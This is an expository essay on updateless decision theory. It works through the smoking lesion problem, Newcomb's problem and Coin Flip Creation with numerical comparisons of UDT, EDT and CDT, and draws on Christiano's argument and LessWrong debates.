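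UDT 1.0 chooses its output for each input separately, which can go wrong when the outputs need to match. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent sees heads, assigns probability q to choosing $20 after tails, and treats q as unaffected by its present choice. Choosing $20 is worth 20q and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent chooses $10 if q is below one third. The same reasoning applies after tails, so the agent can end up with $10 when it could have had $20.

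Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose a policy, which is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. In this version, UDT 1.1, each policy f has the following score:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as in E if A followed f. The agent finds the best policy before it considers its input, then returns the output that policy gives for that input. In the coin example, choosing $20 after either result is worth $20, choosing $10 after either result is worth $10, and the two policies that choose different amounts after different results are worth nothing.

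Susan's program has only one input, "you may smoke". A policy for one input is just an output, so UDT 1.1 compares the same two options as UDT 1.0 and gives them the same scores. Carriers and non-carriers both receive this input, so updating on it would not change her probabilities.

Suppose instead that a scan tells her whether she has the lesion. She now has four possible policies. Always smoking scores −40, smoking after only one of the two results scores −45, and never smoking scores −50. UDT 1.0 also recommends smoking after either result, because smoking after a given result adds 10 points in the half of the runs where that result occurs and changes nothing else.

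So if UDT recommends smoking, the reason is not that it is updateless. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies theories in two independent ways. A theory is evidential, causal or functional according to how it calculates expected utility, and it is updateless if it selects a policy without conditioning on the agent's observation. This classification includes an updateless EDT. If it conditioned on "I smoke" with the population figures, it would still recommend that Susan abstain, because she has no informative observation to disregard. If UDT does better, it must be because "A outputs smoke" is different evidence from "I smoke".

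### Why knowing the source code was not enough

Dai's 2009 post does not mention the smoking lesion, but he later called the problem a central motivation for UDT. He recalled thinking, while reading about it, that EDT would give the right answer if the agent knew her own source code and conditioned on it before deciding. He said this idea "doesn't quite work" but helped him formulate UDT.

It is easy to see why the idea appealed to him. It resembles the tickle defence, but with complete self-knowledge in place of introspection. Susan's source code includes her utility function, so she wouldn't have to guess how strongly she wants to smoke. Let C be the statement that she has this code. If the lesion can influence her choice only by influencing her code, then C screens off her choice from the lesion:

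P(lesion | C and smoke) = P(lesion | C and abstain)

EDT would then favour smoking by 10 points, whatever the common value was.

Dai's remark did not explain what goes wrong. One difficulty is that she may be able to deduce too much from the code. Suppose the code is deterministic, she knows her input, and she is an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what she knows. If the code returns "smoke", she can work this out, and the probability of "C and abstain" is zero. The right-hand side of the equation then requires division by zero, so abstaining has no EDT score and she cannot compare it with smoking. Schwarz found the same gap at the end of deliberation, but here it appears before she begins to deliberate.

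Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, raised this as a general objection to EDT. A sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act the agent will not perform. The theory of learning agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which is based on evidential conditionals, faces a version of the same problem. If an agent's model of itself rules out an action it may take, the model gives no prediction of what would follow.

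Soares and Fallenstein considered it unsatisfactory to avoid the problem by making the agent slightly random. They imagined an agent that is almost certain to choose a worse act and will choose the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on choosing the best act, the agent should conclude that it has been damaged, and it would pay a good deal to be reset. The conditional probability exists, but it reflects the malfunction that would make the agent choose that act.

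The same thing can happen to Susan. Suppose her code returns "smoke", half the people with her code have the lesion, and a rare tremor makes some of them drop the cigarette. If the tremor affects 5 in 10,000 carriers and 20 in 10,000 non-carriers, then P(lesion | C and abstain) is 5/25 = 0.2, while P(lesion | C and smoke) is still about 0.5. The gap of 0.3 is well above the 0.125 threshold for abstaining, so under EDT she would abstain because of a tremor that has nothing to do with her reasons.

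UDT instead uses logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that mathematics already settles. For example, someone who has written a program to compute the billionth digit of pi but hasn't run it might reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Similarly, Susan may know every line of A's code but not yet know what it returns, because she is still carrying out the computation. "A outputs smoke" and "A outputs abstain" then both have probabilities above zero, so she can condition on either without imagining a tremor or a cosmic ray.

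She can also have some knowledge of her output beforehand. *Updateless Decision Theory* compares an agent's knowledge of its own behaviour to a person's knowledge that she is unlikely to walk into a wall at the next opportunity. The agent uses such probabilities when it evaluates its options, but it can't start out certain of the output, because the calculation is meant to find it.

This repair requires departing from ordinary probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent who obeyed that rule and knew her code and input would already be certain of her output. Dai called handling logical uncertainty an open problem and described maximising expected utility under it as a temporary placeholder. According to the wiki entry, the area still lacks a proper formalisation. It is also unclear how long an updateless agent should think before choosing, since thinking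 about a program is itself a way of learning. If she reasons by proof instead of by probability, she may find spurious proofs, which validly derive absurd consequences from an output that A will not give.

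## Conditioning on the output and what it reveals about the lesion

Logical uncertainty lets Susan suppose that A outputs "smoke" even though she knows A's code. Whether she should smoke then depends on how much evidence that supposition gives her about the lesion. In an impromptu tutorial around 2012, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that it gives her none. Dai endorsed a transcript of the tutorial as a good explanation of why UDT solves the problem when EDT doesn't, and wrote that none of the earlier discussions he had seen on LessWrong had really "gotten it".

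### Christiano's argument

Christiano began with AIXI, an idealised learning agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter programs. It compares its options by feeding each possible output into these programs and calculating how much reward follows. This treats the agent as outside the world and sending signals into it.

Suppose engineers build an approximate version of AIXI and run it on an ordinary computer. The agent could model the world as physics plus a special rule by which its choices overwrite the voltages on its output wire. But the computer is a physical object, so physics alone already predicts those voltages. If the agent adopts the simpler, physics-only model, its predictions don't depend on which output the agent feeds in, so the model gives every option the same score and has no effect on the choice.

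The choice then depends on which other models fit the observations. One of them might be physics plus an arbitrary exception, such as a reward for outputting one specific string of digits. That exception takes about one extra line of code, whereas a program that finds the output wire and overwrites its value is long. So the agent gives the arbitrary exception more weight, and Christiano concluded that the agent would behave erratically.

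Christiano's remedy was for the agent to condition on its output instead of overwriting it, and to choose the output with the highest conditional expected utility. An agent that knows its own code can treat both its output and the resulting utility as mathematical facts. It is uncertain about both, but the uncertainties are connected. For example, it might know that its utility will be 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs 0, without knowing which it will output. DiGiovanni had complained that many people think of themselves as algorithms because they want particular verdicts. Christiano at least had another reason, since he arrived at the idea from a problem about physical computers.

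He described the result as essentially EDT with one change. EDT conditions on "the action that you took", and he called the "you" a "vague indexical". An indexical is a word such as "I" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it and where. UDT instead conditions on the statement that a particular piece of code outputs a particular action, which refers to the same thing whoever considers it.

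Christiano illustrated the difference with candy. One class of agents likes candy and always dies early, while the other likes candy less. An agent who learns she has eaten candy can infer that she is probably in the class that dies early, even though eating candy does not shorten anyone's life.

Suppose there are 50 candy lovers, who all die early, and 50 other agents, who don't. If 45 of the candy lovers and 15 of the others eat candy, then 45 of the 60 eaters die early. An agent who knows only that she ate candy should therefore expect to die early with probability 0.75. For an agent who knows only that she didn't, the probability is 5/40, or 0.125. In both cases, the act is informative because the agent doesn't know which of the hundred agents she is. But an agent who has read her own utility function knows whether she is a candy lover. If she is, she is already certain that she will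 die early, and learning that her code outputs "eat" can't make her more certain.

In Susan's case, people with and without the lesion might have the same utility function, or even the same code. Reading her code might then change the probability that she has the lesion without settling whether she does.

### The premises and the derivation

Christiano stated the conclusion in a sentence and did not list his assumptions. Applied to Susan, the argument needs four.

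1. Susan knows her code, including its utility function.
2. She does not yet know what the code outputs, and she gives each possible output a probability above zero.
3. The lesion bears on smoking only through features that she can read in the code, and she knows how probable those features make the lesion.
4. Nothing linked to cancer computes or predicts the output.

As before, C is the statement that she has this code. Premise 1 lets her take C as given throughout. Let q be P(lesion | C), which is her probability for the lesion once she has read the code but before she considers its output. Premise 2 ensures that she can condition on either output. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, then gives:

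P(lesion | C and A outputs smoke) = q × P(A outputs smoke | C and lesion) / P(A outputs smoke | C)

The right-hand side equals q if the fraction equals 1. This happens when learning that she has the lesion would not change her probability that this code outputs "smoke". The lesion might be relevant to the output in a way that the code doesn't show, but premise 3 rules this out. Alternatively, whatever gave people the lesion might have taken the output into account, and premise 4 rules that out. So the fraction is 1:

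P(lesion | C and A outputs smoke) = P(lesion | C) = q

The same steps give q for "A outputs abstain". Premise 4 also covers the step from the lesion to cancer, so a carrier's probability of cancer is 0.9 and a non-carrier's is 0.1, whichever output Susan supposes.

The argument also assumes that Susan treats two facts as correlated only when she has a reason to. Probability theory alone would let her treat unrelated facts as correlated, but the assumption is modest. Someone who learns that the billionth digit of pi is 7 learns nothing about her lungs, unless a geneticist used that digit to decide who should get the lesion. The output of Susan's code is also a mathematical fact, and by premise 4, nobody has used it in this way.

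The output of Susan's program affects how common the lesion is among abstainers, but not how likely she is to have it. Suppose that 1,000 people each run one of two programs. Susan's program runs in 500 of them, of whom 400 have the lesion. The other 500, of whom 100 have the lesion, run a program that outputs "abstain". If Susan's program outputs "smoke", the standard figures hold, and 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of abstainers have the lesion. If it outputs "abstain", all 1,000 people abstain, and half of them have the lesion. In both cases, 400 of the 500 people who run her program have the lesion, so q is 0.8. The original EDT calculation gave Susan a 20 percent probability of the lesion if she abstained, but that is the rate among people who run the other program, and she would still be running her own.

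The example also shows why Susan must know more than her code. Suppose she knew that 80 percent of smokers are carriers, but not how many of the people with her program are. If she then learned that her program outputs "smoke", she would infer that her group is among the smokers and that most of its members are probably carriers. Her estimate of q would rise, and smoking would be bad news again. Christiano's agent avoids this because she knows from the start that candy lovers die early. If Susan knew both figures, however, she could work out her output in advance, contrary to premise 2. This second difficulty disappears if very few people run her code, because the statistics then describe other people's programs.

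Premise 1 has the agent know its own code, which a UDT 1.1 agent can't learn from its input because it chooses its policy before it receives any. Dai intended the agent to use quining, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its full text from instructions it already contains. According to *Identity and quining in UDT*, the agent uses this text to work out which parts of the universe its decision affects. The post argues that this method fails in a certain class of decision problems. In Susan's problem, the method should identify the line of the world program that runs A as affected by the decision, but not the line that draws the lesion.

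A commenter on *Counterfactuals* objected that it makes no sense to ask what a mathematically specified decision theory would do "if it had the smoking lesion", though he accepted that uncertainty about one's own mind is a real problem that humans face all the time. The premises answer this objection by treating the lesion as a fact about the people who run the code, so it need not alter the theory itself. However, a lesion that altered Susan's code without her knowledge would break premises 1 and 3.

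### The calculation for Susan

Susan's probability of cancer is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, whichever output she supposes. Cancer costs 100 and smoking is worth 10, so the scores are:

UDT score of smoking = 10 − 100 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = −80q

UDT score of abstaining = −100 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = −10 − 80q

Smoking wins by 10 whatever q is.

| q, the probability of the lesion given the code | Smoke | Abstain |
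|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.2 | −16 | −26 |
| 0.5 | −40 | −50 |
| 0.8 | −64 | −74 |
| 1 | −80 | −90 |

When q is 0.5, the scores match CDT's. The two scores from the original EDT calculation are in different rows of the table. The −64 for smoking is for someone whose probability of the lesion is 0.8, and the −26 for abstaining is for someone whose probability is 0.2. Susan's code puts her in one row, so she can only compare the two scores in that row.

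She may still learn very bad news from reading the code. If it contains a liking for nicotine that is far more common among carriers, q might be 0.9, and her expected utility would be low whatever she did. She also does not need to know q exactly. If she thinks it might be 0.5 or 0.8, smoking is better by 10 in both cases, so it is better overall as long as her output would not change the probability she assigns to each value.

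Abstaining looks even worse if smoking offers some protection against cancer. Suppose smoking lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.85 for carriers and from 0.1 to 0.05 for everyone else. Smokers still get cancer much more often, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.69, compared with 0.26 for abstainers. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. Under EDT with the population statistics, smoking scores −59 and abstaining −26, so EDT recommends giving up the protection as well as the pleasure. Under UDT, smoking scores 5 − 80q and abstaining −10 − 80q, so smoking wins by 15.

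### When the output does carry news

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's job is to work out what the agent's code will output. Suppose it gets this right 99 percent of the time, whichever output the code gives. Then the UDT scores are:

UDT score of one box = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

UDT score of two boxes = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

A UDT agent takes one box. Her output is informative even though she knows her own code, because the predictor has worked out something that she has not. If she initially thinks each output is equally likely, her probability that the million is in the box is 0.5. In the equation from Bayes' theorem, with the million in place of the lesion and "one box" in place of "smoke", the fraction is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 instead of 1. Conditioning on "A outputs one box" therefore raises the probability of the million from 0.5 to 0.99, and conditioning on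 "A outputs two boxes" lowers it to 0.01.

The predictor can be much less accurate than this, because taking one box has the higher score whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. It also doesn't have to run an exact copy of the agent's code. *Towards a New Decision Theory* counts another program as logically related to the agent's even if the two return the same output on only some inputs. For Newcomb's problem, it is enough that the predictor's program usually matches the agent's on the input "choose one box or two".

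How the predictor achieves its accuracy also matters. Suppose it checks only whether a person has usually said that she would take one box. The agent knows what she has said, and her choice now can't change it. If her past statements give the million a probability of m, taking one box scores 1,000,000m and taking both scores 1,000,000m + 1,000, so she should take both. A UDT agent who had foreseen the game would have adopted the policy of praising one-boxing in public and then taking both boxes. If everyone knew how this predictor worked and did the same, it would almost always be wrong.

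We can also put a predictor into the smoking lesion problem. Suppose an evil predictor examines people before they are born and implants the lesion in those it expects to smoke. The lesion still causes cancer, but it no longer makes anyone smoke. If the predictor is right about Susan's code 99 percent of the time, her probability of the lesion is 0.99 if A outputs "smoke" and 0.01 if A outputs "abstain":

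UDT score of smoking = −80 × 0.99 = −79.2

UDT score of abstaining = −10 − 80 × 0.01 = −10.8

UDT now recommends abstaining, by 68.4 points. CDT still recommends smoking, because Susan either has the lesion or doesn't by the time she chooses.

If the predictor is right only 80 percent of the time, UDT scores smoking at −64 and abstaining at −26, the same scores EDT gave in the original problem. If half the population smokes, the statistics are also the same, since 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of abstainers have the lesion. EDT relies on those statistics alone, so it recommends abstaining in both problems. CDT recommends smoking in both. UDT recommends smoking in the original problem and abstaining in the one with the predictor. UDT is indifferent between the two acts when the predictor is right 56.25 percent of the time, which corresponds to the gap of 0.125 at which EDT was indifferent.

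To see why UDT treats the two problems differently, suppose 1,000 people run Susan's code. With a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time, about 800 of them have the lesion if the code outputs "smoke", and about 200 have it if the code outputs "abstain". In the original problem, the same number have the lesion whichever the code outputs. If q is 0.8, that number is 800, and each of them only loses 10 points by abstaining.

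Some people still deny that anyone can consistently smoke and take one box. In a later LessWrong debate, one participant argued that the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem share a structure in which an earlier state causes both your choice and the outcome you care about, and the choice you would otherwise prefer goes with the worse outcome. He concluded that a decision theory must recommend either smoking and taking two boxes or abstaining and taking one. He accepted that smoking is right where the tickle defence works, but argued that such a case is no counterexample to EDT, because a counterexample needs a correlation that remains after the agent has accounted for everything she knows about herself.

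Christiano's argument suggests a reply. People who run the same deterministic code on the same input do the same thing, so a survey of them couldn't find a correlation between smoking and the lesion. If the output is still informative once Susan knows her code and how common the lesion is among people who run it, the lesion must depend on what the code outputs. That is true of the implanted lesion but not of the ordinary one. The abstract description omits this difference, so it doesn't show that the two problems require matching answers. His opponent in the debate made a similar point without mentioning code. He said that in Newcomb's problem the earlier state includes all the details of how you decide, and it affects the money through your choice.

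A related theory, presented in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, draws the same distinction in causal terms. Yudkowsky extended the diagrams that causal decision theorists use so that they can represent correlated computations, one of which is the decision-maker. He reports that the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem but gives the causal answer in Solomon's Problem, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. It also cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where, in the simplest case, the other player runs the same computation. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* suggests more generally that the usual account of what causes what may be wrong in problems like Newcomb's, and that CDT might do as well as EDT once we correct it. The person who filmed Christiano's tutorial thought Christiano had been describing Yudkowsky's theory, but another reader replied that the description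 fitted both theories.

### What the code adds to the tickle defence

Christiano's argument resembles the tickle defence, since both hold that Susan already knows whatever her act could tell her about the lesion. In a discussion of *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, someone asked why the agent can't check whether she enjoys smoking. The answer was that she can in some versions of the problem but not others, and that people disagree about what the actual scenario is. An agent who can read her whole code doesn't have to rely on noticing the right feeling.

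The code also covers everything between the desire and the decision. In the earlier example, the 1,800 carriers and 200 non-carriers with a craving were equally likely to smoke, so once an agent noticed her craving, smoking was no further evidence of the lesion. Suppose instead that the lesion also weakens people's resolve, so that 90 percent of carriers with the craving smoke but only 50 percent of non-carriers do. Among people with the craving, 1,620 of the 1,720 smokers have the lesion, or 94 percent, but only 180 of the 280 abstainers do, or 64 percent. The gap of 0.30 is well above 0.125, so an EDT agent who knows only that she has the craving would abstain. If weak resolve appears in the code, for example as a rule that gives extra weight to immediate pleasures, Susan can read that too. Reading it may raise q, but q is then the same for both outputs.

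Her code also shows exactly how much she wants to smoke, but not how her desire compares with a typical carrier's. Premise 3 therefore requires her to know what the features of her code indicate.

The two arguments differ most over Newcomb's problem. Eells's agent takes both boxes because she already knows the beliefs and desires on which the predictor bases its prediction. A UDT agent knows her beliefs and desires in even greater detail, but she doesn't know what they will lead her to choose, which the predictor has already worked out. She therefore learns nothing new about the lesion from her choice, but she still learns about the million.

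Eells could object that the agent will know her choice by the end of deliberation. The million is then either in the box or not, and learning what she does will tell her nothing more, so she should take the extra $1,000. The UDT reply is that the output is the choice she reaches at the end of deliberation. If her code reconsidered a provisional answer, that would be part of the computation, and a good predictor would have taken it into account. Someone who thinks the agent can always choose again, independently of anything the predictor foresaw, will not accept this, but their view implies that the predictor is less accurate than the problem states.

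An EDT agent who knew her code, knew what it indicated about the lesion and was still uncertain of its output would calculate almost the same scores as a UDT agent, because "I smoke" and "A outputs smoke" would nearly always be true together for her. She would smoke in the ordinary problem, abstain if a predictor had implanted the lesion, and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Christiano acknowledged this similarity when he said that the procedure he had just described "was really EDT".

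"I abstain" and "A outputs abstain" can differ in truth value when something, such as the tremor, can interfere between the output and the act. The tremor made "I abstain" evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, but "A outputs abstain" is not such evidence, because it describes only what the code returns, before the tremor can affect her hand. Conditioning on the output therefore leaves q unchanged, and UDT still recommends smoking.

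## When the lesion affects which algorithm the agent runs

Unlike the tremor, a lesion that partly determines Susan's code might make the code's output evidence about her type. Christiano's argument can then fail in two ways. Susan may not know which code she has, or she may know every line of it while the lesion correlates with the code's output and not with anything she can read in the code.

### When Susan does not know her code

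Suppose each person runs one of two programs. L outputs "smoke" and N outputs "abstain". L runs in 400 of 500 carriers and 100 of 500 non-carriers. Susan knows these numbers but doesn't know which program she runs.

The statement "L outputs smoke" is no use to her, since she already knows it and it doesn't settle what she will do. She needs "my algorithm outputs smoke", and "my" is an indexical of the kind Christiano wanted to remove. If her algorithm outputs "smoke", she runs L, and 400 of the 500 people who run L have the lesion:

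P(lesion | my algorithm outputs smoke) = 0.8

P(lesion | my algorithm outputs abstain) = 0.2

The gap is 0.6 and the scores are −64 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, so a UDT agent who conditions on "My algorithm outputs smoke" abstains. That statement now means the same thing as "I smoke".

Growing more confident about which program she runs doesn't help. Suppose a scan that is right 99 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the lesion, reports that she runs L. Among people who get that report, 80 percent of those who run L have the lesion, as do 20 percent of the few who run N, so the gap is still 0.6.

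It does help to read the parts of the code through which the lesion acts. Suppose Susan can read all of her code except one module, and half the people whose readable code matches hers have the lesion. Because of the hidden module, 55 percent of the carriers in this group run programs that output "smoke", against 45 percent of the non-carriers. Her probability for the lesion is then 0.55 if her algorithm outputs "smoke" and 0.45 if it outputs "abstain":

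UDT score of smoking = 10 − 100 × (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.55) = −44

UDT score of abstaining = −100 × (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.45) = −46

The gap of 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.125, so she smokes, though only by 2 points.

| Programs that output "smoke" (carriers, non-carriers) | Gap | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 0.6 | −64 | −26 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.2 | −48 | −42 |
| 55%, 45% | 0.1 | −44 | −46 |
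| 50%, 50% | 0 | −40 | −50 |

The readable code can also favor smoking by making her nearly certain whether she has the lesion. Suppose it contains a craving that raises her probability for the lesion to 0.9, while the hidden module still leads 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of non-carriers to smoke. Her probability is then 0.97 if her algorithm outputs "smoke" and 0.69 if it outputs "abstain", and that gap of 0.28 is too large for smoking to be the better choice. But if the readable code makes her more than about 96 percent sure that she is a carrier, her output changes the probability so little that smoking is better again.

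All these figures share a problem, because L and N can't both consist only of this calculation. Given the same numbers, it would return the same output in both. For the link to hold among people who reason as Susan does, their programs must also contain something the calculation leaves out, such as the hidden module.

Dai designed UDT for a program that can recover its own text by quining. In the comments on *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, he asked how humans, who can't do this, should make decisions. He tentatively suggested that "me choosing option A" could mean that everything with my experiences and memories chooses it. If all 1,000 people share Susan's experiences, she learns nothing about the lesion by supposing that they all smoke, because 500 of them have it either way. Smoking scores −40 and abstaining −50.

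Another reader replied that two people could have identical experiences even if one of them has a hidden rootkit (software that conceals itself from the system it runs on) that makes him defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The lesion could be such a rootkit. In that case, people with Susan's experiences would not all choose alike, and if she assumed they did, she would be ignoring the lesion's influence. The same reader thought it might be better to ask whether the reasoning behind a choice would occur to the other person and convince him. Someone objected that this repeats the original assumption, because it treats the line of reasoning as a small agent with perfect knowledge of itself.

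Even a machine can't fully trust its quine, the stored description of its own code. Participants in the discussion concluded that a program couldn't notice an error in that description unless some outside device read its real code back to it. A lesion that changed the code but not the description would therefore put a machine in Susan's position.

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* goes further. Under one of its proposals, an agent's output is evidence about its code even after the agent has read that code correctly. Suppose a robot reads that its source code is "A" and takes action X. No code can produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken action Y, it would have had different code and would have read something else. In the comments, the post's author compares this with the smoking lesion problem and expects the approach to have "a lot in common with EDT". If Susan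 has read that she runs L, supposing that she abstains means supposing that she runs a different algorithm. If that algorithm is N, her probability for the lesion drops from 0.8 to 0.2, as it did before she read anything.

### When the lesion goes with the output

Now suppose Susan knows her whole code and carriers tend to run programs that output "smoke". We can imagine a sorter who runs each program in a large stock, puts it in a "smoke" pile or an "abstain" pile, and then hands the programs out. Carriers get a program from the "smoke" pile with probability 0.8, and non-carriers with probability 0.2.

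Susan reads her program from beginning to end. Nothing in the text tells her which pile it came from, short of working out what it returns, so she gives the lesion a probability of 0.5 and each output a probability of 0.5. Writing C, as before, for the statement that she has this code, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(lesion | C and A outputs smoke) = 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8

P(lesion | C and A outputs abstain) = 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2

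The scores are again −64 and −26, so UDT by conditioning abstains. An indexical can't explain the result this time, because "A outputs smoke" is about one particular program. Knowing her code better wouldn't help her either, because the only fact she lacks is its output, and the sorter used that output.

Abstaining is not obviously a mistake here. The evil predictor gave a UDT agent a good reason to abstain by implanting the lesion in people it expected to smoke. The sorter is similar in that, if many people run Susan's program, about 80 percent of them have the lesion if it outputs "smoke" and about 20 percent if it outputs "abstain". But the sorter only assigns programs and doesn't implant lesions. Whatever Susan's program outputs, 500 people in 1,000 have the lesion, about 500 smoke and about 500 get cancer, for a total utility of 500 × 10 − 500 × 100 = −45,000. Her output affects only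 which people run her program, so she should be indifferent if she cares about everyone equally, but abstain if she cares only about whoever runs her program.

Could a link like this arise without a sorter? Dai discussed a similar question in the comments on Oesterheld's *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. In Oesterheld's version of Newcomb's problem, most people who take both boxes have a certain gene. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a near-perfect predictor, looks at your DNA instead of simulating you, and puts in the million if you lack the gene.

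Dai replied that the right choice depends on how Omega came to look at that gene. If UDT agents take one box, the genes that correlate with taking both are those that cause compulsions or lead people to decide by some method other than UDT. If UDT agents take both boxes, genes that lead people to use UDT also correlate with taking both. If Omega looks at the most common gene that correlates with taking both, and a UDT gene would be the most common if it were included, UDT agents do better by taking one box, which keeps their gene from being included. But if Omega picked a gene at random from the whole genome and it happened to correlate with taking both boxes, the choice has no effect on how many boxes hold a million, so UDT agents should take the extra $1,000.

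Oesterheld had compared his case with Yudkowsky's chewing gum problem, in which a gene both causes throat abscesses and inclines people to chew gum. Dai grouped that problem with the random gene case, because nobody had chosen the gene for its correlation with chewing gum in order to give its carriers abscesses. Oesterheld was not persuaded. He argued that if UDT agents refused gum, that would change whether UDT agents tend to have the gene, unless one already knew that the gene has no effect on how they decide whether to chew gum.

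I think Dai's test is the right one to apply to Susan, with one qualification. An ordinary lesion changes the code, for example by adding weight to immediate pleasures, without running the program to see what it returns. "Carriers tend to run programs that output smoke" summarises the result. Another commenter on the same post imagined AIs whose source code contains a constant called TMP3. AIs in which TMP3 is true tend to take one box, and Omega looks only at TMP3. An AI that reads its code can find the value and, whatever it is, take both boxes without changing what Omega has done. Susan can do the same with smoking if she knows what to look for. The qualification is that she may know the statistics but not the mechanism. Her output would then be evidence that her code contains whatever the lesion puts there, and she would be no better off than if a sorter had given her the program.

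### Wiping the slate clean

AlephNeil's proposal that UDT "wipe the slate clean" of whatever the lesion wrote does away with the link altogether.

He explained this with tree diagrams, in which each fork belongs to the Player, who chooses freely, to Nature, whose probabilities are fixed from the start, or to Omega, whose branch depends on the Player's strategy. He admitted that the smoking lesion problem seems at first to have the same tree as Newcomb's problem with an imperfect Omega. He then replaced the Omega fork with a Nature fork, arguing that the lesion influences the Player's source code and Newcomb's predictor does not. With a Nature fork, the lesion has a probability of 0.5 whatever Susan does, so smoking scores −40 and not smoking scores −50. Replacing the fork looked like cheating to one reader.

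AlephNeil's argument has some merit. Decision theory gives advice, which is only useful to an agent that can follow it. If the lesion has hard-coded smoking into a person's algorithm, no argument will change that, and statistics about people running that code don't describe people who choose. His answer is also self-consistent. If 1,000 people all set aside their existing programming and choose afresh, they all smoke and half of them have the lesion, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion for his answer to ignore.

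But in the problem as stated, the lesion influences people's choices. AlephNeil removes that influence, much as CDT does, without explaining how the agent could do this. The lesion may have written the code that does the wiping, so carriers might be worse at it or less inclined to try. His reason for treating Newcomb's problem differently is also weak, because a correlation can be reliable whether or not its source has interfered with the agent's code. The clean slate is a reasonable way to read the problem, but as a defence of UDT it assumes what Christiano tried to derive, that the agent's output is no evidence about whether it has the lesion.

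### Coin Flip Creation

In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein (2017) pressed this objection. He argued that if an algorithm rewrites its own source code, physics has determined the rewriting too, so the rewriting can correlate with events that are not copies of the algorithm. He devised a case, Coin Flip Creation, to show what an agent would lose by ignoring such a correlation.

In this case Omega presents you with Newcomb's problem and tells you that it created you. On the day you were born it flipped a coin. If it came up heads, Omega made you someone who would take only box A in this problem, and it put $1,000,000 in box A. If it came up tails, Omega made you someone who would take both boxes, and it left box A empty. The other box holds $1,000. You don't know how Omega fixed your choice. It may have given you a particular decision theory, or added one hard-coded rule to an ordinary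 human brain.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box A | $1,000,000 | $0 (never happens) |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 (never happens) | $1,000 |

Under EDT, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. CDT gives the coin even odds whatever you do, so the expected payoffs are $500,000 and $501,000, and it recommends taking both. Treutlein thought that EDT was right and that this counted against the usual verdict on smoking. The coin corresponds to the lesion, and the contents of box A correspond to cancer. The coin is not a decision algorithm and makes no predictions, and he saw no difference between how it affects your choice and how the lesion affects Susan's. He granted that an agent who has noticed her own utility function may learn nothing more from smoking, but held that as long as the act still provides evidence, she should use that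 evidence.

If UDT wipes the slate, it takes both boxes and always finds box A empty. In Treutlein's second version, Omega still flips the coin and creates you, but then simulates your decision and fills box A according to the simulation. The payoffs and correlations stay the same, yet he expected UDT to take one box this time, and he found it confusing that the best choice should change.

UDT may not need to take both boxes even in the first version. Omega resembles the sorter, with probabilities of 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. One commenter, who had spent years applying UDT to every problem he could find, argued that the set-up makes it provable that taking one box means finding the million, and that UDT needs no other information. He thought that a selfish UDT agent would take one box and an altruistic one would be indifferent, as in Susan's case with the sorter. He also listed uncertainty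 about one's own source code among UDT's unsolved problems. Vladimir Nesov described the choice as one between worlds to live in. An algorithm that outputs "one box" can't be running in the tails world, because Omega would have put a different agent there. He added that if you learn how the coin fell, you should do whatever it calls for, since an agent with that policy can exist in both worlds.

Treutlein thought this reasoning would carry over to the lesion. By not smoking, a UDT agent would make it more likely that her algorithm runs in someone without the lesion. UDT would then agree with an updateless version of EDT, at least in this problem, which he said would be a relief because updateless EDT seems easier to formalise. The inference works if the lesion is correlated with the algorithm's output, but that is the point in dispute. To create someone who will take one box, Omega has to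 know what the code it installs will return, and no one in the ordinary story knows this about Susan. If Omega used a hard-coded rule, an agent who could read her own code would find the rule and learn how the coin fell before choosing.

Others denied that the case tests decision theories at all. One commenter imagined three gurus who teach CDT, EDT and a logical decision theory (the family that includes UDT) to orphans created by Omega. Each guru gets one heads child and one tails child. Both EDT children conclude that they should take one box. The heads child does so and gets the million, but the tails child somehow takes both. The other two pairs get the same results, so each pair receives a total of $1,001,000 whatever it was taught, and the heads child's success is no evidence for EDT. Treutlein answered that Omega would have allowed for the guru, perhaps by making the tails children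 unable to find EDT convincing. Each child would then do what he had freely decided to do.

*No, EDT did not get it right all along* similarly objects to the question itself. We can sensibly ask which decision procedure we would want to run in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to it, but in Coin Flip Creation the coin has already settled which procedure runs. A commenter on that post added that we normally picture an agent who asks us what to do and then does it, whereas Omega has built these agents to ignore our answer. Treutlein's defence is that physics fixes everyone's choices, including in Newcomb's problem. That is true but doesn't answer the commenter's point, because an ordinary deterministic agent can still respond to a good argument.

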